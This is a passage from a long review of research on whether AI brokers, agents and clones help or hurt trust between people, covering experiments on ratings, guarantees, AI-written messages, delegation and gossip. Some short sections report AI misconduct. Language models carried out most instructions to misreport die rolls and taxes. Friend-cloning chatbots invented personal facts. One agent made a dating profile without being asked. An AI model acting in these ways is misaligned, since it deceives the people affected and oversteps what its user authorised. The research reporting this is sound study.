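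The result may have other explanations. People left ratings after fewer than 3% of their interactions, and they had to open a separate profile to see a seller's ratings. Nineteen of the 25 states had ratings for only four weeks before the remaining states got them, which is little time for reputations to form. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the launch of a little-used rating system than about reputation in general.

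### After the broker steps back

Germany Talks, a project run by newspapers, comes closer than any of these to a broker that introduces people and then leaves. An algorithm pairs strangers who live near each other and, where possible, disagree about politics. The organisers put them in touch if both accept. The pair meet wherever they like and talk about whatever they want, unobserved.

Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023), in *How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization*, studied the 2018 round. Among people who accepted before their partner did, they compared those whose partner then accepted with those whose partner did not. All of these people had therefore been willing to meet, and the researchers adjusted for what the partners knew about them when deciding.

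A week after the official meeting date, people who had the chance to meet someone with opposing views scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on an index of social cohesion. The index combined general trust in people with the belief that people care about others' well-being. The rise was modest, but it followed a single conversation, and the index measured social trust directly, which none of the cooperation games did.

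Pairing like-minded people had no statistically significant effect on the same index, and their political views became more extreme. A matchmaker that favours similar people, as Cognibit does with personality, may therefore lose some of the benefit, though people with similar personalities can differ politically. Fang and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to pleasant personal contact, and found signs that a bad meeting could cancel or reverse it.

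Their survey could not show whether the rise lasted beyond a week. Findings differ on how long such effects last for a related outcome, dislike of people who support another party. Santoro and Broockman (2022), who paired supporters of opposing parties for video calls, argue that the effects usually fade. *Bridging the divide*, a summary published by CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, describes an experiment in which the effect remained after three months.

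Users of a commercial broker may also give it the credit when a meeting goes well. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) argues from eBay data that buyers may judge the whole platform by a single transaction. Someone who has had ten good stays through Airbnb might likewise conclude that Airbnb chooses its hosts well, but remain just as wary of a stranger who offers a room outside the platform.

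## The case that brokered relationships build less trust

Airbnb guests may learn very little about strangers from their good stays, because every host has a rating to protect. Critics of brokered relationships think this problem is general, because people come to trust one another by taking risks and finding that the other person does not take advantage. If a broker penalises misbehaviour heavily enough, nearly everyone behaves well, and people can't easily tell who would have done so anyway. Two people might then deal with each other happily for years and still not trust each other without the broker.

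### How a penalty hides character

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how large this effect might be. Suppose Tom thinks there is an even chance that Ines is trustworthy. Trustworthy lodgers always pay the rent on time, and untrustworthy ones do so 20% of the time. Ines pays her first month on time. Out of 100 lodgers like her, all 50 trustworthy ones would have paid on time, along with 10 of the others. So 50 of the 60 who pay on time are trustworthy, and Tom should now be about 83% confident that Ines is too.

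Now suppose that Tom found Ines through a broker that bans late payers, and that the threat of a ban makes untrustworthy lodgers pay on time 95% of the time. Out of 100 lodgers, an average of 97.5 would pay on time, and 50 of those are trustworthy. Ines's on-time payment therefore raises Tom's confidence that she is trustworthy only from 50% to about 51%.

| | No penalty | Broker's penalty |
|---|---|---|
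| Chance that Ines pays the first month on time | 60% | 97.5% |
| Tom's confidence that she is trustworthy, once she has paid | 83% | 51% |
| Chance that she would pay the next month with no penalty in force | 87% | 61% |

The penalty cuts Tom's risk of a late payment in the first month from 40% to 2.5%. But when Ines pays, he learns almost nothing about how she would behave without it. The chance that she would pay without a penalty rises only from 60% to 61%.

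More good behaviour raises Tom's confidence, but slowly. If untrustworthy people behave well with probability *q*, independently each time, his confidence after *n* good acts is 1/(1 + *qⁿ*). With the penalty in force, Ines would have to pay on time for 32 months to give Tom as much reason to trust her as a single on-time payment would without the penalty.

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that Tom knows how strongly the penalty affects people. It covers only what he learns about Ines, but critics also worry that people who rely on guarantees get little practice judging anyone.

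### Yamagishi's theory

The worry that brokered relationships build less trust comes from the work of Toshio Yamagishi, the Japanese social psychologist who distinguished trust from assurance. According to *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, people can get assurance by dealing repeatedly with the same few partners, who then have a reason to behave well. This protects them from cheats, but they miss better opportunities elsewhere. People who trust strangers find it easier to leave these partners. Other researchers call this the "emancipation theory" of trust.

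Some experiments fit the theory. Cheshire and Cook (2004), in *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty*, describe a study by the sociologist Peter Kollock in which some traders knew what the goods were worth from the start, while others found out only after negotiating. The second group was more likely to stay with partners who had been honest, even though new partners might have offered better deals. Cheshire and Cook also report that, when uncertainty is high, people with little trust in others are the quickest to commit to a partner, while more trusting people keep looking for longer.

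Yamagishi (2011), in *Trust and Social Intelligence*, turned this into a theory about learning. He argues that distrustful people avoid risky dealings, so they get little practice in working out what others think and intend. When they do take a risk, they are easier to fool, and the bad experience confirms their distrust. He therefore disagrees with most of the hundreds of Japanese students he asked about two proverbs, one advising people to regard everyone as a thief and the other promising that they will never meet a devil as they go through life. About two thirds of the students thought that people who believed the first were smarter.

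If he is right, trusting people should be better judges of others. Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*, tested this with 107 first-year women students, in groups of 11 to 16 who knew each other slightly. Each student decided how much of 500 yen to contribute to her group, then guessed which of the others had contributed at least half. The guesses were right 55% of the time on average, only a little better than a coin toss. More trusting students guessed somewhat more accurately, with a correlation of 0.24 after adjusting for personality and other factors.

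A correlation of that size means trust accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. It also can't show whether practice makes people better judges, as Yamagishi's theory requires, or whether good judges are more trusting because trust is less risky for them. Other researchers have doubts about the theory itself. Hayashi and Yosano, in *Trust as an adaptive strategy*, re-examined an earlier finding that trusting people react more strongly to bad news about someone, and concluded that the questionnaire behind it was a poor measure for the purpose. Suzuki (2006), in *Social Networks and General Trust*, notes that some later social research did not support the theory.

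Yamagishi was also writing about close-knit relationships that keep people away from strangers. AI brokers can offer assurance between strangers, so their users meet new people and could get practice they would otherwise have missed. How much practice they get depends on what the broker leaves for them to judge. A later section covers Ko Kuwabara's experiments on whether penalties also change what people expect of strangers in general.

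### Favours, bargains and contracts

*Risk and trust in social exchange* (Molm, Takahashi and Peterson, 2000) provides the best-known experimental support for the idea that trust grows from risk. It compared two ways of exchanging benefits. In negotiated exchange, such as buying a used car, two people bargain and reach a binding agreement, so each is certain to get what the other promised. In reciprocal exchange, each person does something for the other without knowing whether or when the favour will be returned, as when two colleagues help each other with their work from time to time.

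Reciprocal exchange made people trust their partners more and feel more attached to them. In reciprocal exchange, a partner's trustworthy behaviour also had a greater effect on trust. This fits Tom's example, since a good act reveals more when the other person was free not to do it. Molm's *Power, Trust, and Fairness* (2003) reports the same advantage for reciprocal exchange across a wider programme of research, in which people also considered their partners fairer.

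But only one of the two kinds of exchange involves bargaining, so they differ in more than risk. *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange* (2006) argues that bargaining draws attention to the conflict between two people. Each can see that a better deal for one is worse for the other, and knows that the other is deliberately pushing for more. When a friend returns favours only occasionally, the reason is less clear and the imbalance is harder to notice. In an experiment with 40 students, participants saw more conflict and less fairness as the researchers made reciprocal exchange more like negotiation. The experiment had only ten people in each condition and measured perceived fairness rather than trust. Still, bargaining, rather than the guarantee, may explain some of the lower trust in the earlier work.

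The difference matters for AI brokers because many of their guarantees, such as an app's rule against cancelling dates, are the same for everyone and involve no haggling. An AI agent that settled the rent might even spare Tom and Ines an argument. The sociologist Edward Lawler, however, holds that people who complete a joint task, such as reaching an agreement, feel good about it and credit some of that feeling to the relationship. If so, Tom and Ines would lose that benefit by leaving the negotiation to software.

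Contracts can also increase trust, at least while they are in force. Robbins (2016), in *When Social Constraints Increase Trust*, asked 1,388 Americans how much they would trust imaginary car mechanics, and another 1,419 how much they would trust a fellow student to do their part of a group project. Each participant read ten descriptions, in which details such as contracts and penalties varied at random. On a 0-to-10 scale, a binding contract raised trust by 0.61 points for mechanics and 0.37 for students. Financial penalties raised it by 0.75 and 0.56. Handshakes and verbal promises had little or no effect.

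Participants also indicated whether each rating reflected the situation or the person's character. Financial penalties raised trust in the mechanic by 1.41 points among those who attributed their rating entirely to the situation, and by 0.28 among those who attributed it entirely to character. Those who credited character were more trusting with or without a penalty. Robbins did not assign people to these explanations, so trusting someone may have led participants to credit that person's character, rather than the reverse.

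These results are more compatible with Molm and colleagues' findings than they might seem. Robbins counts confidence in someone's incentives as trust, whereas Yamagishi would call much of it assurance. The participants also never had to say what they would expect once the contract ended. Robbins cites researchers who studied this by introducing penalties and then removing them. They argue that penalties raise trust at first but undermine it in the long run.

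Robbins also draws on the finding that people often attribute behaviour to character even when circumstances explain it, which complicates the critics' case. If Tom forgets about the broker's ban, he may trust Ines too much, becoming 83% confident in her when he should be only 51% confident. If they later stopped using the broker, he would expect her to pay on time 87% of the time when the true chance was 61%.

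### What ratings did to friendships on CouchSurfing

CouchSurfing, a site where travellers stay with strangers for free, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. The sociologists Paolo Parigi and Bogdan State analysed about two million ties that its members formed between 2003 and 2011, while the site was growing fast and its reputation system was still developing. Strahringer and Corten report in *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange?* that after the site introduced reputation features, members named fewer people they had met there as close friends.

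Parigi and Karen Cook later said that ratings made relationships easier to start but weakened them once members had accumulated enough reviews. Stanford News' *Trust erodes over time in the online world, Stanford experts say* quotes an early host who had never invited a stranger home before and stayed up late listening to one. After the site had grown, members were more calculating about whom they hoped to meet. They welcomed the ratings, partly for safety, but found their encounters more predictable.

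The ratings may not have caused all of this. People who joined an obscure hospitality site in its first years were probably more adventurous and more eager to make friends than those who joined once it was well known. Early friendships may also have had longer to deepen. Parigi and Cook said it was unclear whether technology worked the same way in other online communities.

Strahringer and Corten tested the idea in a laboratory with 168 people, mostly students, in groups of six. In each of 20 to 30 rounds, players paired up and agreed how many units to send each other. Each player could then send up to five units more or fewer than agreed. In some groups, players saw only how their own partners had treated them, while in others they saw how everyone had treated everyone else. At the end, players could give up to €1 to each of the other group members, and they rated how close they felt to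 each one.

Players were more generous when the whole group could see what they did, and earned 50.4 cents a round compared with 47.0. But their generosity had less effect on closeness, about 43% less when the researchers measured closeness by gifts and 32% less when they used the ratings. This fits the critics' argument, because a generous player whom everyone could see might only have been protecting their reputation.

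Each good act counted for less, but there were more of them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Closeness averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 whether or not the group could see everyone's record, and the gifts did not differ significantly either. In both conditions, a typical player ended up with one close partner and four who were more distant.

Making records public also didn't lead more strangers to trade with each other. Of all possible pairs, 57.1% traded at least once when records were public, compared with 60.5% when they were private. Strahringer and Corten suggest that players who could see everyone's record found a good partner sooner and had less reason to try others.

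Strahringer and Corten think CouchSurfing may have turned out differently because its members did each other favours without agreed terms. A host who gives a traveller a bed and an evening's conversation is offering more than a player who sends a few extra units. Dating and friendship seem closer to CouchSurfing. However, the laboratory study separated the effect of the ratings from the growth of the site more cleanly than the CouchSurfing data can.

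### The first risk

Defenders of brokers can accept that penalties make good behaviour less revealing and still argue that the critics are making the wrong comparison, because a cautious person's alternative to a protected meeting is often no meeting. Suppose Tom won't take a lodger if he sees more than a 10% chance of late payment. Without the penalty, the risk is 40%, so he leaves the room empty and learns nothing about Ines. With it, the risk is 2.5%, so he lets her move in.

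Once Ines moves in, Tom can observe plenty that the broker does not police. Nobody will ban her for leaving the washing-up, so if she washes up anyway, he learns something about her. A considerate housemate may still be bad with money, but living with Ines gives Tom chances to take other small risks, such as lending her the car. He would never have had those chances without the guarantee.

Yamagishi's theory gives this reply some support. If distrustful people stay distrustful because they avoid strangers, a guarantee that persuades them to meet a few might make them less distrustful. Cheshire and Cook also stress that strangers need something to fall back on when trust fails, such as the law. In research they describe, people who changed partners every round cooperated only slightly more when they could show trust by choosing how much to risk, and the effect soon faded. People who kept the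 same partner entrusted more and cooperated more. A broker might therefore help most by getting two people through their first few meetings, after which they can rely on what they know of each other.

Brokers also leave many risks in place. A dating service can check identities and ban people who commit fraud or violence, but it can't stop a date from being bored, unkind or uninterested in a second meeting. Few people would want to learn whether someone is violent by taking the risk, but people can usually survive rejection and disappointment, and the way someone handles another person's feelings is useful evidence. Schilke and colleagues describe relationships that begin with minor exchanges and move on to larger ones as each person honours the small obligations. A broker that guards only against serious harm leaves that process largely intact.

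The critics have a better case against services that also take over the small risks. When two AI twins hold the first conversation, neither person has to make an awkward opening remark or wait for an answer. Known's ban on messages before the day of the date has a similar effect. Such services may make dating less painful, but they also remove chances for people to show each other patience or tact.

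### Which features are guarantees

An AI broker's features differ in whether they change how the other person has reason to behave.

| Feature | Effect on the other person's incentives | What good behaviour then reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, forfeited deposits and cancellation penalties | Make certain kinds of misconduct costly | Little about the conduct they cover, but as much as before about the rest |
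| Ratings that future users will see | Make any conduct that users rate costly or rewarding | Less than it would without ratings |
| Identity checks | Make bans and bad ratings harder to escape | Less, if there are penalties to escape |
| Compensation paid by the operator | None, unless the operator recovers the money from the offender | About as much as before |
| Match summaries, compatibility scores and lists of mutual friends | Little or none, unless mutual friends will hear what happened | About as much as before |

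Amata suspends people who cancel two dates in a row, which acts as a guarantee that a date will turn up. A user whose date arrives therefore learns little about that person's reliability, but can still learn other things about them over dinner. Ratings show users how people have behaved and give everyone a reason to behave well. Identity checks matter because, as Cheshire and Cook explain, people with bad reputations online can often return under a new name.

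Screening lodgers affects Tom's trust differently from penalizing them. Suppose the broker can't ban anyone, but screens lodgers well enough that Tom starts out 80% confident in Ines instead of 50%. One on-time payment then raises his confidence to about 95%, because an untrustworthy lodger would still have paid only 20% of the time. Accurate screening gives Tom more confidence at the start, and he can still learn from what Ines does later.

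If the broker repays Tom for unpaid rent but doesn't penalize Ines, Tom can take the risk of trusting her and still learn whether she is trustworthy, because she is free not to pay. But Ines may be less impressed by his trust, since he had little to lose.

Even a broker that only provides information could leave people with less practice in judging others. A user who lets an app choose every date can still learn a lot about each person they meet, but does not learn how to choose whom to date.

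## The case that speaking through an agent makes people trust each other less

Suppose Ines pays the rent late and writes to Tom to apologise. He judges how sorry she is partly by the effort it took her to think about what the delay meant for him and admit that it was her fault. If an agent can produce an equally good apology in a few seconds, he learns much less about her from the same words. Critics of delegation expect the damage to spread, because once agents are common, Tom may start to doubt even the messages Ines writes herself.

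People already use AI to draft apologies and to decide how to end a relationship, as Haupt describes in *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life*.

### Why effort counts as evidence

According to signalling theory, a signal is more believable when it would be hard to fake. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten apology, which is more convincing than a text message because it takes longer and is harder to fake. AI makes a thoughtful message easy to produce whether or not the sender cares, so such a message is now only weak evidence that the sender cares.

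Zhu and Molnar use a simple formula for how a reader should judge someone who might have used AI. With *p* as the chance that AI wrote the message, it amounts to:

Impression of the sender = (1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *A*

Suppose readers rate their impression of a sender as 6 on a seven-point scale when they know the sender wrote the message unaided, and 4 when they know the sender used AI. If AI writes a quarter of all messages and readers can't tell which, they should give every sender 5.5. If it writes three quarters, they should give every sender 4.5. Ines would then lose 1.5 points for an apology she wrote herself, because so many other people use AI.

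Readers might rate AI users lower because they see using AI as a sign of coldness, or because they learn less from the message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested these explanations by including unfriendly messages. They asked 280 people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent a message thanking them, apologising, bragging or blaming them. Half the participants saw a label saying AI had helped write parts of the message, though ChatGPT had written every message, labelled or not. Participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

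| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he was being nice, but had no significant effect when he was being unpleasant. This fits the second explanation. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, people most often said he needed help finding the right words, and few blamed bad character.

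An AI label therefore makes a kind message weaker evidence about the person who sent it, in roughly the way a broker's penalty makes a good deed weaker evidence about the person who did it. The label may also have some benefits. If Tom's agent sends the rent reminder, Ines may hold it against him less than if he had written it himself.

### Labelled and unlabelled messages

Experiments on this question began before ChatGPT. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles that humans had written. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) report in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* that readers trusted the hosts less when their profiles were labeled as written with an AI writing assistant. Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) studied "smart replies", the ready-made answers that messaging apps suggest. Zhu and Molnar report that smart replies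 can make people's language more positive, but that people thought worse of partners they believed were using them.

Later work has mostly confirmed that disclosing AI use lowers trust. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that disclosure in these experiments reduced trust even among people who already suspected AI use, because they saw using AI as less legitimate. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships.

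Outside experiments, however, most messages carry no label, and readers seem to give the sender the benefit of the doubt. Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from an imaginary sender. People who knew AI had written it formed a much worse impression of the sender than people who knew the sender had written it. But people who were told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if no AI had been involved. Even those who were told AI might have written the email formed overly favourable impressions. Participants had reason to be more careful, since 46% of them had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

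Joos and colleagues found much the same with newer models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Gemma 3 rewrite six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, then asked 214 people to rate an unlabeled mix of originals and rewrites. Rewriting had no detectable effect on trust. When judging which posts AI had altered, readers were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

Undisclosed AI assistance can increase readers' trust in a writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write about political questions with and without AI. In the main study, writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. Readers who did not know which version they were reading judged the writers of AI-assisted text to be friendlier, more confident and better educated. The more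 the AI distorted readers' impression of these writers, the more readers trusted them. The writers had not become more trustworthy, so readers could lose this trust after meeting them.

These results support the critics' view of messages that people know are AI-written, but give less support to their prediction about messages people write themselves. The best evidence for that prediction comes from a crisis helpline in India, where trained people answer WhatsApp messages without AI. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 conversations and found that the share in which clients suspected they were talking to AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Impersonal or repetitive answers were among the triggers. When counsellors reassured these clients, 55% became less suspicious.

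The suspicion more than tripled in nine months but was still rare. Some of it may have been about the automated messages that open many of the helpline's conversations. But the figures include only people who voiced their doubts, and those who kept quiet might have been just as suspicious.

### ChatGPT as the partner in five games

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants had money at stake, unlike people rating imaginary senders. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played games in pairs and 647 tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's. In each game, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, but that player still received the winnings.

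Two of the five games were the prisoner's dilemma and a version of the trust game in which the first player could send 2 units, which the experimenters tripled to 6. The other three worked as follows:

- In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation paid best for everyone, but a player who cooperated alone got very little.
- In the coordination game, the two players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list of five.
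- In the ultimatum game, one player offered a share of 10 units, and both got nothing if the other refused.

When the use of AI was disclosed, each player made one choice in case a human was deciding and another in case ChatGPT was. Players were less trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT decided.

| What the player did | When a human decided for the partner | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner (trust game) | 74% | 62% |
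| Returned after being trusted (trust game) | 2.55 units | 2.35 units |
| Cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated (stag hunt) | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet (coordination game) | 69% | 60% |
| Offered to the partner (ultimatum game) | 4.81 units | 4.53 units |
| Smallest offer accepted (ultimatum game) | 4.12 units | 4.17 units |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The largest was in trust, which fell by 12 percentage points. The last row shows a small rise in what players demanded, which made refusals more likely.

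In other groups, players could delegate secretly, so nobody knew whether their partner or ChatGPT had made a decision. The drop disappeared in these groups, even though players expected others to delegate. On an index of how much players' choices contributed to earnings, those who were unsure scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 for players who knew they were dealing with a human. Players delegated 41% of their decisions when delegation was hidden and 38% when it was open. They most often delegated the choice of whether to trust, 55% of the time when delegation was hidden and 51% when it was open.

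Much of the players' reaction seems to have been to the machine, and the experiment does not show that they resented their partner for delegating. The index fell from 0.69 to 0.65 even when ChatGPT took over at random rather than by the partner's choice. It fell further, from 0.71 to 0.63, when the partner had chosen to delegate, but players' concern for the partner's earnings did not differ significantly between the two situations. Players also made a choice for a human and another for ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

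Some of the distrust was also reasonable. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so players had no reason to distrust it there, but in the trust game it often returned little. This was an early version of ChatGPT, and current models may play differently.

Dvorak and colleagues also let some players personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Their partners treated the personalised version no better than the unpersonalised one. An AI twin that has learned from years of someone's messages would imitate them much more closely, so this result doesn't rule out that people would treat a twin better.

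### Vague instructions and dishonesty

People may also have reason to distrust an agent because of what its user has told it to do. Ines might never falsely tell Tom that another landlord has offered her a cheaper room. But she might tell her agent to get the lowest rent it can, and she might not ask how it did so.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. In the first study, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point that they or their software reported, so they could earn more by overreporting. The researchers compared people reporting the rolls themselves with three ways of instructing software to do it.

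| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Specified what the software should report for each number | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest dataset to train the software | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

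The pattern was nearly identical in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate. It fits the idea that people want to profit from cheating without having to say so explicitly.

The last figure probably overstates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who set the dial in the middle may have been compromising between two goals that both sounded acceptable. The main results still held when Köbis and colleagues measured how much people exaggerated instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

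In a further study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which is closer to how someone would use a personal agent. By their own account, they asked for at least some cheating in about a quarter of their instructions, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In this die-rolling task and a similar experiment on tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-rolling task and 60% in the tax task.

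The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and they became much more honest when the user's instructions explicitly banned misreporting. Neither task involved deceiving someone in a conversation. But the results suggest that a human go-between provides a check that software may lack. Maya might refuse to invent a rival landlord for Ines, so Tom has some reason to trust what Maya tells him.

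Delegation had this problem before AI agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who needed a human agent to divide money tended to choose those who would give away the least. The paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged prosocial behaviour, so delegation may bring out selfishness in some situations and generosity in others.

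### What people feared from their friends' clones

A clone or twin takes delegation further than a drafted apology because it can hold whole conversations. For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about eight possible uses of clones. They also built chatbots of six participants from 100 messages each, and three of each participant's online contacts chatted with that participant's chatbot for five minutes.

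People liked the idea of owning an AI clone more than the idea of hearing from one. Many potential owners wanted the software to keep up with friends' posts and comment on them. Several people who would receive these comments said they would be displeased, and one said it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. They objected that they would still be making an effort while their friend would not. Some also expected to become warier of everyone on the platform, including people without clones, as critics predict.

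The chatbots also made things up. One contact asked a friend's clone to name the worst film it had seen, and it chose *The Room*, a popular answer online. The contact knew the friend had never seen it and trusted the clone less afterward. A stranger would have believed the answer. Participants said a clone would shape their impression most when they did not know its owner, as is usual in matchmaking. They were also less likely to raise a problem with a stranger than with a close friend, so the owner might never hear about the mistake.

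Owners wanted control over what a clone revealed, and many wanted to supervise it directly. Jack Luo had no such chance, because his agent made him a dating profile without being asked. If a clone offended someone, owners said they would take responsibility and sort it out in person. That could repair some of the damage, and a few participants thought laughing with a close friend about a clone's mistakes might bring them closer. Most of these answers were predictions about imaginary products, and people may react differently after using real ones.

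### Fair agents and familiarity

Defenders of agents argue that people object to how machines behave, or are expected to behave, and that better agents would overcome this. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence. Its 1,152 participants played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Some played with humans and others with a language model, and all knew which.

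The researchers gave the model one of three characters. The cooperative version tried to help its partner, the selfish version pursued its own gain, and the fair version balanced its own interest with the common one, slightly favouring its own. People cooperated significantly less with the cooperative and selfish agents than with other humans. They cooperated with the fair agents at about the same rate as with humans.

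The most helpful agent did worse than one that sometimes broke its promises. Participants who played with cooperative agents were split over whether to return the cooperation or take advantage of it. Those who played with fair agents expected most other people to cooperate, and this expectation was the strongest predictor of whether they cooperated themselves. An agent that always gives way may therefore do its user little good, because others learn that they can exploit it.

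The experiment shows that people can cooperate with a partner they know is artificial. But these agents played for themselves, whereas an agent that negotiates the rent represents Ines, and its fairness is not evidence that she is fair. Participants also broke promises to the fair agents more often than to humans.

It is unclear whether the aversion will fade as people get used to AI. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, players who had used ChatGPT before reacted no better than those who hadn't, although players with more positive attitudes to AI did react better. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosure reduced trust less among people who viewed AI favourably. Neither finding shows how years of everyday use would affect people's reactions. Dvorak and colleagues' players got no feedback between games, so they could not learn that ChatGPT was more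 cooperative than they feared.

Familiarity should help most with fears that turn out to be wrong. If Tom learns from experience that agents keep their word, he has no reason to go on treating them as cheats. He would still be right to think that an apology sent through Ines's agent took her no effort. People may adapt by putting more weight on things an agent can't easily do for someone, such as apologising in person.

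### Whether to tell the other person

People who disclose that they are using an agent usually lose some of the other person's trust, but if they say nothing, they keep that trust only until the other person finds out. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) points out that readers may credit a person with text that AI wrote, then think worse of that person once they learn the truth.

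Suppose, as before, that Tom would rate Ines 6 if he thought she wrote the apology herself and 4 if she admitted using AI. If he would rate her only 2 after catching her hiding it, she does better on average by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%. Readers can rarely spot AI from the text alone, so silence is probably the better choice in a single exchange. It is riskier between housemates, who have many chances to notice that someone's messages sound nothing like their conversation. The 2 is a guess, because the experiments described here measured the harm from disclosing AI use but not the extra harm from being caught hiding it.

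If people who admit using AI lose trust and people who hide it do not, fewer will admit it, and readers will have less reason to believe anyone. Senders might lose less trust if they say what they used AI for. Zhu and Molnar describe a study by Glikson and Asscher (2023) in which an AI-assisted apology seemed less sincere and earned less forgiveness, but the effect was smaller when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar. Ines could tell Tom that she wrote the apology herself and had software fix her English.

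The law makes some of these decisions for the sender. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. California's law on bots, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

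Dvorak and colleagues doubt that transparency rules are enough, because people in their experiment cooperated least when they knew that AI was deciding. They suggest combining such rules with independent testing of the systems. Testing would give people better reason to trust an agent, but it would not show them what its user thinks or feels. The EU rule also applies most clearly to an agent that talks directly to Tom. If Ines has AI draft an apology and sends it from her own account, she can still choose whether to tell him that AI drafted it.

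## The case that gossip enforces norms less well when agents carry it

If Ines moves out owing Tom a month's rent, he will probably tell his friends, and she may struggle to get a room from anyone who knows them. Gossip like this punishes bad behaviour even when the victim has no power to, and it warns people who have never met the offender. Critics of AI brokers expect gossip to work less well when agents carry it, because an agent can repeat a false story to thousands of others without risking any friendships.

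### How gossip makes cooperation pay

People sometimes help a person who will never be able to return the favour. This can still pay off if others then help those who are known to have helped, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out when such cooperation can last. Their condition is:

*q* > *c*/*b*

Here *q* is the chance that someone knows their partner's reputation, *c* is what the helper gives up, and *b* is what the recipient gains.

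Suppose everyone helps a partner unless they know that the partner refuses to help others. In each round, a person has one chance to help and one to receive help. Someone who always helps loses *c* and receives *b*, for a gain of *b* − *c*. Someone who never helps loses nothing, but receives *b* only from people who haven't heard about their refusals, for an average gain of (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping is better when *b* − *c* is larger than (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to the condition above.

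If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, cooperation holds only when people know more than a third of each other's reputations. Helpers gain 2 points per round whether people know half of the reputations or a quarter. Those who never help gain 1.5 points when people know half, but 2.25 when they know only a quarter, which is more than helpers gain, so cooperation fails.

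The condition assumes that what people hear is true. If it is, agents seem to have the advantage, because Tom's friends can warn only a few landlords about Ines, while his agent could warn every landlord's agent in the city. But suppose a share *e* of reports are wrong, describing helpers as selfish or selfish people as helpers. On the same assumptions, always helping then beats never helping only if *q*(1 − 2*e*) > *c*/*b*. With the same cost and benefit, if people hear about half of their partners, cooperation fails once more than a sixth of reports are wrong. If they hear about everyone, it can survive until a third are wrong.

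Agents that spread news widely could therefore be somewhat less accurate than Tom's friends and still sustain cooperation. However, this calculation concerns the average person. If errors fall on different people each time, everyone loses a little help, but if every agent repeats the same false story about Ines, nobody will rent to her, even though cooperation in the city may survive.

### What gossip does among people

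In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007), Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues had 14 groups of nine students play a game in which donors could give money to partners who could not pay them back directly. Players also wrote short comments about each other, such as "spendabler spieler" (generous player) and "übler geizkragen" (nasty miser), both quoted in a blog post about the experiment, *facts are no match for gossip* (2007). Donors gave more readily after seeing praise and less readily after seeing an insult. Most players passed on accurate gossip, but comments swayed even donors who could see the partner's actual record. A false comment might therefore do harm even when the facts are available.

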